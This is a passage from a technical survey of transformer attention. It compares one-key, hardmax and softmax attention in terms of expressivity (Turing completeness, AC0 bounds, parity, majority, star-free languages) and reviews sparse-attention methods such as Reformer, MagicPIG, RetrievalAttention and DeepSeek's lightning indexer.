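Both theorems use hardmax attention. One-key attention gives the same results because all the heads are tie-invariant, which Brösamle and Eckstein establish for each kind of head:

- A head that reads a token at a known position has a unique best key.
- A head that checks for a write can have several best keys, such as positions 2 and 6 in the example, but they all have the value 1.
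- Some heads copy information from a marker, such as the start of the output, to all later positions. Before the marker appears, the earlier tokens tie, and their values are all 0.
- A head that a layer doesn't need has only zeros in its matrices, so all keys tie and all values are 0.

Even a search that broke ties at random would therefore work. Brösamle and Eckstein conclude that reading one key per query "does not weaken expressivity for these constructions", and add in an appendix that it is enough for Turing completeness "in our setting".

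The result does not extend to every hardmax transformer. For example, the majority head from the first section stops working with one-key attention. A one-key model can still compute majority by simulating a Turing machine that counts the 1s, but the machine has to read the whole string, so the model generates at least n tokens, while the hardmax head needs only one pass. The theorems don't cover what one-key attention can compute in a single pass, because the simulation generates a token for every step of the machine.

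The guarantee also depends on exact search. If the model reads one wrong symbol, the machine may enter the wrong state, and every later step may be wrong too.

The binary position vectors are a smaller obstacle. Brösamle and Eckstein show that models that rotate queries and keys instead can recover the binary positions from the rotations with r + 1 extra layers, provided that numerical precision grows very slowly with sequence length. The heads in these layers are also tie-invariant.

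### The earlier construction with a fixed size

Merrill and Sabharwal had already simulated Turing machines in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023; conference version 2024), using a decoder with a fixed number of layers and a fixed vector length. Their construction, discussed in the previous section, generates one token per machine step and needs no position blocks. It does need some changes to the standard architecture. For example, a position cannot attend to itself, and each layer can normalise a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole vector.

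Merrill and Sabharwal's model recovers the tape head's position with a hardmax attention head that scores all earlier tokens equally and so returns the average of their values. If a right move counts as +1 and a left move as −1, the average of i moves is the tape head's position divided by i. In the example, the first four moves are +1, +1, −1 and +1, and their average is 1/2, which is the position, 2, divided by 4. A one-key head would return +1 or −1, and neither gives the position. The averaging head is therefore not tie-invariant, and the construction doesn't work with one key per query.

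The average alone does not identify a cell, because the number of moves differs from token to token. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore combine it with 1/i. In the example this gives the vector (1/2, 1/4, −1/2, −1/4), which they scale to length 1. Scaling (2, 1, −2, −1) gives the same result, so the scaled vector depends only on the cell. This is the position vector from the previous section, so a head can use it to look up the cell. Merrill and Sabharwal call it a layer-norm hash because layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, does the scaling.

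Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer finds the tape head in a fixed number of layers by averaging over all earlier tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein's transformer reads only one key per query, but its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the time limit. The hardmax simulation in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) also avoids averaging, by using a different kind of machine that stores its data in queues. Each attention head retrieves the front of a queue from a fixed distance back.

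The fixed size of Merrill and Sabharwal's model also causes the rounding failures described in the previous section, which begin at cell 7 in bfloat16. The exact vector for cell 7 is (0.7, 0.1, −0.7, −0.1), and the one for cell 6 is about (0.6975, 0.1162, −0.6975, −0.1162). In bfloat16, 0.7 and 0.6975 both round to 0.6992, so the two vectors differ only in their smaller entries, which become 0.1001 for cell 7 and 0.1162 for cell 6. The query for cell 7 then has an inner product of about 1.001 with the key for cell 6 and only 0.998 with its own key, so the model reads the symbol from cell 6 when the tape head is on cell 7.

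More precise formats only delay the problem. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that fp16, a 16-bit format with three more binary digits of precision than bfloat16, first fails at cell 8, which the model confuses with cell 7. Going from 32 to 64 bits adds 29 binary digits of precision but moves the first failure only from cell 61 to cell 7,875, which the model confuses with cell 7,874. The cell number doubles about seven times, so each doubling takes about four more digits, as expected from a gap that shrinks like 1/i⁴.

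These failures mean that a model with a fixed number format can simulate only short runs reliably. They don't contradict Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, which lets the precision grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein avoid these failures with their binary addresses. They estimate that bfloat16 is precise enough for their construction up to about 10³⁸ tokens, although the model still needs more layers and longer vectors as the time limit grows.

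## The case that one key is too few: what fixed-depth models lose in a single pass

Brösamle and Eckstein's construction generates at least one token for every step of the Turing machine. In a single pass, a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to compute with, however long the input is. Under that limit, one-key attention cannot compute majority or parity, while hardmax and softmax attention can compute both in four layers or fewer.

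### Majority on seven bits

The string 1011010 contains four 1s. The averaging head from the first section returns 4/7 ≈ 0.57, which is more than one half, so the answer is yes. If the sixth bit changes to 0, the average drops to 3/7 ≈ 0.43 and the answer becomes no. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, make the scores equal by setting all query and key parameters to 0.

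Softmax gives equal weights to equal scores, so the same head works there. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) compares the average with 1/2 + 1/(2n), so that a tie counts as a no. This threshold is slightly too high for odd n (for example, it equals 4/7 when n = 7), but 1/2 + 1/(4n) works for every length.

Suppose a one-key head reads the seven bits from an end marker, so its query is always the same. The score of a position then depends only on its place in the string and the bit it holds, which gives 14 combinations. The head in effect ranks these combinations and retrieves the highest-ranked one that occurs in the input. If "position 3 holds a 1" ranks first, the head retrieves the same thing from 0010000 as from 1111111, although the answers should differ. A model that always reads position 3 and repeats its bit is right on 84 of the 128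 possible strings.

Seven such heads could read all seven bits, and a feed-forward network could then count them. This approach runs into problems when the input grows but the number of heads stays fixed.

### A head can depend on bits it never reads

Counting the tokens that can reach a position does not settle whether one key is too few. In a one-key model with H heads per layer, one layer gives each position information copied from at most H + 1 tokens, its own and the H it retrieved. After L layers the limit is (H + 1)ᴸ. With six layers of eight heads this is 531,441, so the last position of a million-token input cannot have collected every token. It can still compute some functions that depend on all of them, because each head compares its query with every key before choosing one.

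The AND head from the first section reads a single key, but its output can depend on every bit because every bit can affect which key it reads. Amiri and colleagues raise this objection to the short proof themselves. A valid proof has to account for how heads choose their keys as well as what they read.

### Fixing a few bits to capture every head

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, whose journal version appeared in 2020, found a way to do this. The proof uses restrictions. A restriction fixes some of the input bits at chosen values and leaves the others free. Hahn showed that for any one-key transformer and any fraction C below 1, every sufficiently long input length n has a restriction with two properties:

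- At least Cn of the bits remain free.
- The output depends on at most c of the free bits, where c does not grow with n.

Suppose that C = 0.9, c = 50 and n = 1,000. The restriction fixes at most 100 bits, and at most 50 of the others affect the output, which leaves at least 850 that don't. Flipping any one of these changes the parity but not the output, so the model gets one of the two strings wrong. The model also fails on majority, because once the influential bits are also fixed, the output is constant, but the remaining bits could still be all 0s or all 1s.

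The proof constructs the restriction one layer at a time. In the first layer, it goes as follows:

1. Take one head at one position, and suppose that the position's own bit is known. Each other position has a bit value that would give it a higher score with this head. Rank the positions by these best possible scores. If a position near the top holds its better value, the head will never read anything ranked below it. Fixing that one bit therefore "captures" the head.
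2. Some positions rank near the top for a great many heads. Fix those first, since each fixed bit captures many heads at once. This uses up only a small share of the bits.
3. Fix a small random share q of the remaining bits, choosing each value by a coin flip. A head with k candidates near the top escapes only if none of them happens to receive its better value, which has probability (1 − q/2)ᵏ.
4. Each vector in the first layer now depends on a bounded number of free bits. Treat these vectors as the inputs to the second layer, and start again.

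In the third step, with q = 0.1 and k = 200, each head has about a 1 in 28,500 chance of remaining uncaptured. But a million-token input has at least a million heads to capture in each layer, so about 35 of them would remain. Hahn handles this with the Lovász local lemma, which says that if each event in a large collection is unlikely enough and depends on only a limited number of the others, there is some chance that none of them happens. The second step limits the dependence by ensuring that no bit is a candidate for too many uncaptured heads. Some choice of fixed bits must therefore capture all the heads.

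Random restrictions come from circuit theory, where Furst and colleagues used them to prove that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. Hahn needed a different way to construct them, because the circuit proofs did not seem to extend to networks that compute with real numbers. Hahn's result holds for vectors of any length and unlimited precision, and for feed-forward networks that compute any function, so only more layers or more heads can help.

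The proof's weakness is that c is very large. With one head per layer and k = 200, each vector in the first layer may depend on 401 bits, and the formula for the second layer contains 2⁴⁰¹, a number with 121 digits. The theorem therefore shows what happens as inputs grow without limit, but it rules out nothing for a model of several layers at the input lengths people use.

Amiri and colleagues later proved that the bound holds for every vector in every layer, not only for the output. They used this result to show how many tokens a one-key model must generate to solve problems like parity.

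### What separates AND from parity

Hahn's theorem also applies to AND, but it leads to no contradiction there, because fixing a single bit at 0 makes the output 0 whatever the other bits are. No restriction that leaves even one bit free can make parity constant.

The same distinction explains why the two-layer one-key transformer described by Hao and colleagues can recognise palindromes, strings that read the same backwards. In the first layer, each position looks up its mirror image and records whether the two symbols differ. In the second, the last position searches for a recorded mismatch. On abcca it finds one at position 2, where the b is paired with the c at position 4, and rejects the string. Every symbol matters to the answer, but a single mismatched pair is enough to reject the string. Hahn gives the example of recognising strings made of some number of a's followed by the same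 number of b's. One a in the second half is enough to reject such a candidate.

Recognizing balanced brackets is more like computing parity. Hahn fixes the first fifth of the string as opening brackets and the last fifth as closing ones, then applies the theorem. The free brackets can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but the model's output depends on only a bounded number of them.

A one-key transformer cannot compute a function if, for some fraction of the input, fixing that much of it never forces the answer, whichever positions and values are chosen. The converse is false. Consider the function that accepts strings that either start with 0 or have an odd number of 1s. Fixing the first bit at 0 forces a yes, but on strings that start with 1 the problem is still parity, which a one-key transformer cannot compute.

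### Every one-key transformer is a shallow circuit

Hao and colleagues proved their AC0 limit differently, by converting any one-key transformer of fixed depth into a family of circuits. The limit rules out parity, majority and every other problem known to lie outside AC0, including sorting, integer multiplication and integer division.

The proof first replaces the numbers in the transformer with a record of where they came from. At the input, each position records its symbol, its index and the length of the string. After each layer, it adds the records of the positions its heads retrieved. These records are enough to work out every vector in the original model. For strings of 1,023 bits, the first record takes 22 bits: 2 for the symbol (which may be an end marker) and 10 each for the index and the length. A layer with one head doubles this to 44, and a layer with eight heads multiplies it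 by nine. If the numbers of layers and heads are fixed, a record for a string of length n therefore takes at most a constant times log n bits.

A lookup table for a function of a · log₂ n bits has nᵃ rows, which is polynomial in n, and AND, OR and NOT gates can implement it in three levels. The circuit uses these tables to compute the score of every pair of positions, then compares the scores in parallel. For each key, one AND gate checks whether that key scores at least as high as every other key, and another checks that no earlier key has the same score. The circuit selects the winning key's record and then computes the next layer. Each layer of the transformer adds a fixed number of levels to the circuit.

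The proof would also work if each head retrieved a fixed number k of keys, because the records would still be short. It fails for hardmax because an average over an arbitrary subset of positions can take exponentially many values, so the tables would no longer have polynomial size. Hardmax can compute majority, which fixed-depth models that retrieve k keys per head cannot.

Hao and colleagues prove by a short reduction that recognizing balanced brackets is also outside AC0. They read each 0 in an n-bit string as an opening bracket and each 1 as a closing one, then add n opening brackets before the string and n closing brackets after it. The result is balanced exactly when the original string has as many 0s as 1s. An AC0 circuit for balanced brackets could therefore test whether a string has equal numbers of 0s and 1s, which Furst and colleagues had proved no AC0 circuit can do.

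### Parity with one average and one lookup

For hardmax, parity takes only two layers if each position knows its index divided by the length, i/n, and whether its index is odd. The first layer averages the bits. For 1011010 this gives 4/7. The second layer looks up the position whose i/n matches that average, using the score

2 · (i/n) · (4/7) − (i/n)² = (8i − i²)/49

For positions 1 to 7 the numerators are 7, 12, 15, 16, 15, 12 and 7, so the head retrieves position 4. Because 4 is even, the string has an even number of 1s. If the string has no 1s, the head needs a start marker at position 0 to retrieve. The second layer reads one key with a unique highest score, so a one-key head would work equally well there, which leaves the average as the only step that one-key attention cannot replace.

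Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, had already constructed a softmax transformer for parity. Strobl and colleagues report that it uses the same two facts about position. But a model that generates text does not know the final length in advance, which makes i/n awkward to use in practice. Kozachinskiy and colleagues remove this requirement with a four-layer softmax construction that also works with causal masking and needs no layer normalisation. They also prove that one layer cannot compute parity, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer softmax transformer grows no faster than √n, up to logarithmic factors. Majority stays within this limit, but parity has sensitivity n.

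Losing majority matters more in practice than losing parity, because softmax models learn majority in training but can compute parity mainly in theory. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of small trained transformers. Theories that assume one-key attention predict that both tasks are hard. The trained models learned majority and also solved it on longer strings than they had trained on, but on parity they could not even fit their training data. The one-key theories were right about parity, though probably for the wrong reason, because Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure to training rather than to a limit on what the architecture can express.

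### Exactly the star-free languages

An upper limit like AC0 doesn't establish which languages within it one-key transformers can recognize. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, answered this exactly for models with no position vectors and strict masking, meaning that a position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself.

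A language here is a set of strings. The star-free languages are those that can be built from single symbols, the empty string and the empty set using union, concatenation and complement (taking all the strings that are not in a set). They are called star-free because these operations do not include the star of regular expressions, which means "repeat any number of times". Some languages that seem to need a star are still star-free. For example, (ab)* contains the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on. It is star-free because it is the complement of the set of strings that start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. By contrast, parity is not star-free, and neither is (aa)*, the set of strings made up of an even number of a's and nothing else.

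A one-key transformer can check whether a string is in (ab)* in two layers. In the first, each position gives all earlier positions the same score and takes the rightmost, so it reads the symbol just before it. It records an error if that symbol is the same as its own, or if it is the first position and its symbol is b. In the second layer, the last position searches for an earlier error. It accepts if its own symbol is b and neither it nor any earlier position has recorded an error.

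For (aa)*, every position starts with the same vector because every symbol is an a. Only the first position has nothing before it, so after one layer it can differ from the rest, but all the later positions retrieve the same vector and stay identical. After two layers, only the first two positions can differ from the rest, and so on. A six-layer model therefore ends with the same vector at the seventh and eighth positions, so it gives the same answer for seven a's as for eight and must get one of them wrong. Unlike Hahn's bound, this argument applies even to very short strings.

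The general proof uses linear temporal logic, which describes strings by what happened before or after each position. One of its operators is "since". "P since Q" is true at a position if Q held at some earlier position and P has held at every position between. One head can evaluate this by finding the latest earlier position where either Q held or P failed, and returning whether Q held there. Logicians proved decades ago that formulas built from "since" define exactly the star-free languages, so one-key transformers can recognise all of them. In the other direction, Yang and colleagues show that every vector in such a transformer comes from a finite set that does not depend on the input length, which lets them translate the transformer back into a formula.

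The languages the model recognises depend on its masking and position vectors. With ordinary, non-strict masking, a position can attend to itself, and the model can no longer distinguish one a from several in a row. It therefore no longer recognises (ab)*, but it still recognises the language of alternating blocks of a's and b's. Position vectors make the model stronger. If they consist of sines and cosines that repeat after a whole number of positions, the model recognises exactly the regular languages in AC0. These include (aa)*, because the vectors indicate whether the last position's index is even, but they still exclude parity. Amiri and colleagues also find, under their more permissive rules, that one-key attention handles a regular language in a single pass if and only if the language is in AC0.

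### Leftmost and rightmost ties

The (ab)* checker relied on taking the rightmost of the tied keys. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) showed that, with strict masking and no position vectors, a model that always takes the leftmost tied key is strictly weaker than one that always takes the rightmost.

If all earlier positions tie, the rightmost rule returns the previous symbol, while the leftmost rule returns the first symbol of the string. No scoring lets a leftmost model retrieve the previous symbol at every position, because the previous position would have to be the only match, and each position has a different predecessor. But a rightmost model can imitate a leftmost one with two lookups. To find the first a in the string, for example, it marks every position that has an a somewhere before it, then looks for the only unmarked a.

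Leftmost models correspond to a logic that can express only that something happened at some earlier position, not what has happened since. Jerad and colleagues also describe them as finite-state machines that never return to a state they have left. A machine for (ab)* has to alternate between a state for reading an a and a state for reading a b, so leftmost models cannot recognise this language. Unlike rightmost models, they also cannot find the most recent of several matching items or check brackets nested to a depth of two.

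This weakness arises because the model has no position vectors and relies on the tie rule for information about order. The simulation of Turing machines did not have this weakness because any of the tied keys would work.

Jerad and colleagues combine their result with one by Li and Cotterell to conclude that, at fixed precision, softmax and hardmax transformers without position vectors recognise exactly the same languages as leftmost one-key transformers. Under these conditions, rightmost one-key attention is stronger than softmax, which reverses the ranking so far.

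Averaging keeps its advantage only if numerical precision grows with the input length, though logarithmic growth is enough. When the majority head reads 513 bits, the closest cases are 257 and 256 ones, with averages of about 0.50097 and 0.49903. In bfloat16 both round to exactly 0.5, so the feed-forward network receives the same value in both cases. At any fixed precision the head fails beyond some length, though for 32-bit numbers that length is in the tens of millions.

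### One layer of hardmax attention

Hardmax also differs from softmax in some respects even when it averages over ties. *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2023) proves that a single hardmax attention layer cannot be a contextual mapping, however many heads it has. A contextual mapping gives every token a vector that identifies both the token and its context. The vectors must differ for different tokens, and also for the same token in two sequences that contain different sets of tokens. A feed-forward network could then map each vector to any desired output, so the model could memorise any finite set of examples.

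A small example is enough to show this. Let the tokens be plain numbers, without position vectors, and compare the sequences (1, 2, 5, 6) and (1, 3, 4, 6). A head's score for a key is the product of the query token, the key token and some constant w. For the token 1, there are three possibilities:

- If w is positive, the head retrieves 6 in both sequences.
- If w is negative, it retrieves 1 in both.
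- If w is zero, all four keys tie, and the average is 3.5 in both.

Every head therefore returns the same thing for both sequences, and the token 1 gets the same vector in two different contexts. (The example in Kajitsuka and Sato's proof does not cover the third case, where its two sequences would have different averages. The two sequences here have the same sum, so they cover it.) One-key attention fails here too, because when all four keys tie, it returns 1 for both sequences under the leftmost rule and 6 for both under the rightmost.

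Softmax gives the middle tokens some weight, which is enough to tell the sequences apart. With w = 1, the weighted average at token 1 is about 5.66 for the first sequence and 5.62 for the second. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that one softmax head can distinguish the sequences in any finite collection if no token occurs twice in the same sequence and distinct tokens are not too close together. Earlier proofs treated softmax as an approximation of hardmax, and the best of them needed 2n attention layers for sequences of n tokens.

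The comparison somewhat overstates softmax's advantage, because the theorem guarantees only an extremely small difference between two contexts. This guaranteed difference shrinks exponentially with the fourth power of the number of distinct tokens. For the six tokens in this example, it is smaller than 10 to the power of −100,000, far below what any standard number format can represent, although the actual difference is about 0.04. A softmax layer can in principle distinguish all contexts in a single step, but the theorem does not guarantee that a real model with a large vocabulary could use the differences.

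## The case for retrieving a few keys: hashing, vector indexes and learned indexers

Engineers who build sparse attention usually start from models that already work with softmax. They argue that softmax gives most of its weight to a few keys, so a system that finds those keys can skip the rest and barely change the output. Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026) name this sparsity as one of the main motives for the field in their survey of fast approximations, *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*.

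In *RetrievalAttention*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the attention weight the highest-scoring keys hold in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. On a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the top 1,000 keys held 89% of the weight, averaged over all heads and layers. By the formula given earlier for dropped keys, ignoring the other 99,000 moves a typical head's output by 11% of the distance between the average dropped value and the average kept one. The important keys change from token to token, so a system has to search again for every query. When Liu and colleagues kept using the 1,000 keys that were best for the first generated token, the share of the weight they held fell to 71%.

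Skipping keys saves memory traffic as well as arithmetic. The KV cache of this model takes 125 GB per million tokens, more than an 80 GB data-centre GPU can hold, and full attention reads all of it to generate each token.

### Reformer: sorting keys into buckets

Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya (2020), in *Reformer*, used locality-sensitive hashing to find the keys. Each attention layer works as follows:

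1. It computes queries and keys with the same matrix, then scales the keys to length 1. A position's query and key therefore always land in the same bucket. Each position has to ignore its own key, which would otherwise almost always win.
2. To hash a vector into one of b buckets, it multiplies the vector by a random matrix with b/2 columns and writes the negatives of the results after them. The place of the largest of these b numbers is the bucket.
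3. It sorts the positions by bucket and, within each bucket, by their order in the text.
4. It cuts the sorted list into chunks of equal size. Each query looks at its own chunk and the one before, and attends to the earlier tokens there that share its bucket.
5. It repeats the process with new random matrices and combines the results.

For example, take four buckets and a matrix that sends (x, y) to (0.8x + 0.6y, −0.6x + 0.8y). The vector (3, 1) becomes (3, −1). Appending the negatives gives (3, −1, −3, 1), whose first entry is the largest, so the vector goes into bucket 1. The vector (2, 2) becomes (2.8, 0.4) and also goes into bucket 1, while (−1, 3) becomes (1, 3) and goes into bucket 2. The first two vectors have an inner product of 8, and the first and third have an inner product of 0.

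The chunks are there because buckets vary in size and GPUs work best on equal blocks. Kitaev and colleagues typically use chunks of 128 tokens, twice the average bucket size of 64. If a bucket grows much larger than a chunk, some queries can't attend to all of its keys.

One round of hashing often separates a query from its best key. If each round finds the key with probability p, and the rounds are independent, r rounds find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. We can check this formula against an experiment by Kitaev and colleagues. They trained a one-layer model with full attention to copy a string of 511 symbols, which takes one lookup per symbol, then switched it to hashing without further training. The middle column below applies the formula with p = 52.5%, the model's accuracy with one round.

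| Rounds | Predicted chance of finding the key | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 94.8% |

The formula fits well with fewer rounds but predicts too few errors at eight, so some of the remaining errors must have another cause. Training with hashing removed nearly all of them. A model trained with four rounds reached 99.9% accuracy when tested with four and 100% with eight. But it had learned to depend on hashing, and with full attention it scored 0.8%, the same as guessing among the 127 symbols.

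Reformer nearly matched full attention on image generation with eight rounds of hashing, but it doesn't suit models that are already trained. Mao and colleagues note that most trained models have separate queries and keys, and that their keys differ in length. Mazaré and colleagues tried several hashing schemes on attention heads from a trained model, and Reformer's did no better than reading the same number of randomly chosen keys. They blame its equal chunks, which cut across the buckets, but say Reformer might do better at processing a whole prompt at once, the task it was designed for.

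Small chunks also limit what the model can compute. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) proves that a Reformer with a constant number of layers cannot add up its inputs if the choice of keys each query reads is fixed in advance. Counting the tokens that can reach a position is enough to prove this, because a choice made in advance carries no information about the input.

### MagicPIG: sampling keys instead of ranking them

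Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2024), in *MagicPIG*, kept the hashing but questioned the premise that a few top keys are enough. In some layers of the Llama models they examined, the top 20% of keys held only 70–80% of the weight, and leaving out the rest caused errors of 15–20% in the output. Much of the apparent sparsity comes from the attention sink, the first token of the text, which attracts a large weight regardless of the text. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) cites a measurement of 47% of the weight on that token. The weight is more evenly spread among the other tokens.

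Top-k attention is biased when the weight is spread out, because it always omits the keys with the lowest weights. Suppose 100 keys with the value 10 share half the weight equally, and 900 keys with the value 0 share the other half equally. The softmax output is 5, but top-k attention with k = 100 returns 10. If a system instead draws 100 keys at random, each with a probability equal to its weight, and averages their values, it gets 5 on average, with a typical error of 0.5.

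Sampling also reads fewer keys when attention is more concentrated. Chen and colleagues prove that B draws involve at most 1 + B(1 − w) different keys on average, where w is the largest weight. If one key has 99% of the weight, 100 draws involve at most two different keys on average. Sampling therefore comes close to one-key attention when softmax is close to hardmax.

The difficulty is that a system has to score every key to know the weights. MagicPIG uses hash collisions to draw keys with a probability that it can calculate afterwards. It describes each vector by K bits, each of which records on which side of a random plane the vector lies. Two vectors at an angle θ (in degrees) agree on one bit with probability p = 1 − θ/180, and on all K bits with probability pᴷ. MagicPIG builds L such tables and reads a key if it matches the query in at least two of them. This happens with probability

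u = 1 − (1 − pᴷ)ᴸ − L·pᴷ·(1 − pᴷ)ᴸ⁻¹

With K = 10 and L = 150, one of the settings that Chen and colleagues used, the chances are:

| Angle between query and key | Chance of reading the key |
|---|---|
| 45° | 99.8% |
| 60° | 74% |
| 75° | 15% |
| 90° | 1% |

MagicPIG then computes the exact score of each key it has read and divides the exponential of that score by u. A key with a 1% chance of selection therefore counts 100 times as much when it is selected, because it also represents similar keys that were not.

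Queries and keys point in nearly opposite directions in these models, so almost no key matches a query. MagicPIG therefore subtracts the average key from every key. This changes all inner products with a given query by the same amount, so the softmax weights stay the same. Without this step, MagicPIG retrieved fewer than 0.1% of the keys for a query, and accuracy on retrieval tasks fell almost to zero.

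On RULER, a set of 13 synthetic long-context tasks, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 88.7% with full attention, 86.4% when it read 2% of the keys and 87.6% when it read 4%. Chen and colleagues' tables also show accuracy falling from 77.6% to 72.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although they describe the loss as less than 2% on all kinds of tasks. Sampling beat exact top-k attention on two tasks that involve counting words across the whole text, by up to 3 points on one and up to 8 on the other.

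MagicPIG generated 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens per second, depending on the hardware, partly because it moves most of the KV cache to the computer's main memory, which leaves room on the GPU for more requests. But Mazaré and colleagues calculate that 200 hash tables take 800 bytes per token in each head, while the key and value together take 512.

### Vector indexes and the mismatch between queries and keys

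A vector index organises stored vectors in advance so that a search has to look at only some of them. Bertsch, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *Unlimiformer*, used one to let existing models read whole books. Their models have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, whose heads attend to the encoder's output vectors. Each head would normally need its own index, but Bertsch and colleagues avoided this by moving the key matrix to the other side of the inner product:

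⟨Qx, Kh⟩ = ⟨KᵀQx, h⟩

Here x is the decoder's vector, h is an encoder vector and Kᵀ is the transpose of K (its rows become columns). Each head now searches the same set of encoder vectors with a different query. In a decoder with six layers of eight heads, one index replaces 96: 48 for the keys and 48 for the values.

Each head retrieves as many keys as the model's original context window could hold, which is 1,024 for the model BART. In preliminary tests, these keys held over 99% of the attention weight. Without retraining, the method raised BART's score for summarising government reports from 48.7 to 49.7 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. The baseline was given only the beginning of each report, so the comparison doesn't show how close the method comes to full attention. Mazaré and colleagues add that the shared index does not work for decoder-only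 models, in which every layer produces new vectors to search.

Liu and colleagues found that standard indexes work badly for decoder-only models. One common type groups the keys into clusters and searches only the clusters closest to the query, but it had to scan 30–50% of the keys to find 95 of the top 100. Another type links each key to similar keys and follows those links towards the query, but the search got stuck before reaching the best keys. The cause was the mismatch between queries and keys described earlier. Queries were more than ten times as far from the keys as the keys were from one another, by a measure of distance that allows for how the keys are spread out. When Liu and colleagues searched with keys in place of queries, scanning 1–5% of them was enough.

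RetrievalAttention fixes this by using queries to decide which keys to link. The model already computes a query for every token while it processes the prompt. The system finds the exact best keys for each of these queries, links keys that the same query selected, and then discards the queries. Two keys can therefore be linked even if they are far apart. With these links, a search scans only 1–3% of the keys.

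For each head, the system reads the 100 best keys it finds, plus 640 that it always reads: the first 128 tokens and the most recent 512. On ∞-Bench, a set of tasks with contexts of over 100,000 tokens on average, the Llama 3 model averaged 48.9% this way, compared with 50.4% for full attention. The largest loss was on looking up an entry in a long list of pairs, where accuracy fell from 17.5% to 9%. This loss came from reading too few keys rather than from finding the wrong ones, since an exact search for the top 100 keys scored 8.5%, while retrieving 2,000 keys raised accuracy to 14%.

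At 128,000 tokens, the system took 0.188 seconds per token on a desktop GPU, compared with 0.373 seconds for the cluster index and 0.922 for exact search. The full KV cache did not fit on that GPU.

Building the links takes several minutes for a context of 100,000 tokens, according to Mazaré and colleagues, so it is worthwhile mainly when many requests share one context. Their own method does the slow work before the model receives the text. It sorts the keys into 1,024 clusters, as an ordinary index does. A small neural network for each head then predicts how a query's attention weight will divide among the clusters, and the system reads every key in the 32 clusters with the highest predicted weight, rather than searching the nearest cluster. It also reads the keys for the first token and the latest 2,047. Adding a new text to the index takes a few seconds.

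On a context of 171,000 tokens, this method read 4.4% of the keys and cut the time for one head from 50 to 18 microseconds. It needed about a twentieth of the arithmetic, but the time fell by less because its code had overheads and was less well optimised than the code for full attention. On InfiniteBench (∞-Bench), it roughly matched full attention on questions about novels, but it scored 7.4% on the list of pairs, compared with 21.4% for full attention. Mazaré and colleagues had trained the small networks on books. When the context was a long list of numbers, the predicted clusters were so large that the method read 48% of the keys.

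IceFormer, a system by Mao and colleagues, ranks the keys along random directions and returns a fixed number of the best. A bucket instead sets a fixed threshold of similarity, so a query may find many keys or none. Mao and colleagues prefer ranking because attention weights depend on how keys compare with one another. On CPUs, IceFormer made a Llama 2 model 2.7 times as fast on a set of long-document tasks and kept 99.6% of its accuracy.

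### DeepSeek's learned indexer

The methods so far approximate a model that someone else has trained. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead changed an existing model by adding a small scoring module, called the lightning indexer, and continuing training (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). This method is called DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

For the token at position i, the indexer computes H small queries q₁ to q_H and a weight for each, w₁ to w_H. It gives each earlier token j a score:

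I(i, j) = w₁·max(0, ⟨q₁, kⱼ⟩) + … + w_H·max(0, ⟨q_H, kⱼ⟩)

Here kⱼ is a small key that the indexer computes for token j, separate from the keys of the main attention. The main attention then applies softmax to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or one in 64 at a context length of 128K (131,072 tokens). All its heads in a layer share the same selection.

This is no longer a maximum-inner-product search. Without the max, the score would equal a single inner product, ⟨w₁q₁ + … + w_H q_H, kⱼ⟩, and a vector index could search for the best keys. The max changes the ranking by replacing negative inner products with zero. Suppose there are two queries with weights 1 and 0.5. Token A has inner products of 5 and −4 with them, and token B has 2 and 4. The indexer scores A at 5 and B at 4, but a plain weighted sum would give A only 3 and put B first. The indexer can also rank tokens differently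 from the main attention, so it may leave out a token that the main attention would have weighted heavily.

The indexer still scores every key. *Gated Sparse Attention* points out that the indexer's computation grows with the square of the context length, while that of the main attention grows only in proportion to the length. The indexer needs little computation per key because it uses few heads, short vectors and 8-bit numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs a fiftieth as much per key as the main attention does. At 131,072 tokens, scoring all the keys then takes as much computation as attending to 2,621 of them. Together with attending to the 2,048 selected keys, this is 1/28 of the computation that full attention needs. At a million tokens the fraction is about 1/46, and it can never fall below 1/50. A sublinear search would not have this limit, although there are reasons to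 doubt that one exists for all inputs.

DeepSeek reportedly cut the cost of training and running the model on long contexts by more than half, with similar benchmark results. Ding (2026), a critic of the approach, describes in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* how other developers of open-weight models followed. Zhipu AI used DeepSeek's mechanism in GLM-5 in February 2026, Tencent used a version with added gates in Hy4 in August, and Moonshot AI combined a similar version with another kind of attention in Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. MiniMax-M3 selects whole blocks of tokens, and Alibaba's recent Qwen models select blocks of four tokens.

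Several of these families also reduce the indexer's computation by reusing one layer's selection in other layers. DeepSeek does this in its V4.1 models, and Zhipu AI does it in later versions of GLM. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) presents another index that works across layers.

### Why the top keys and a random sample are enough

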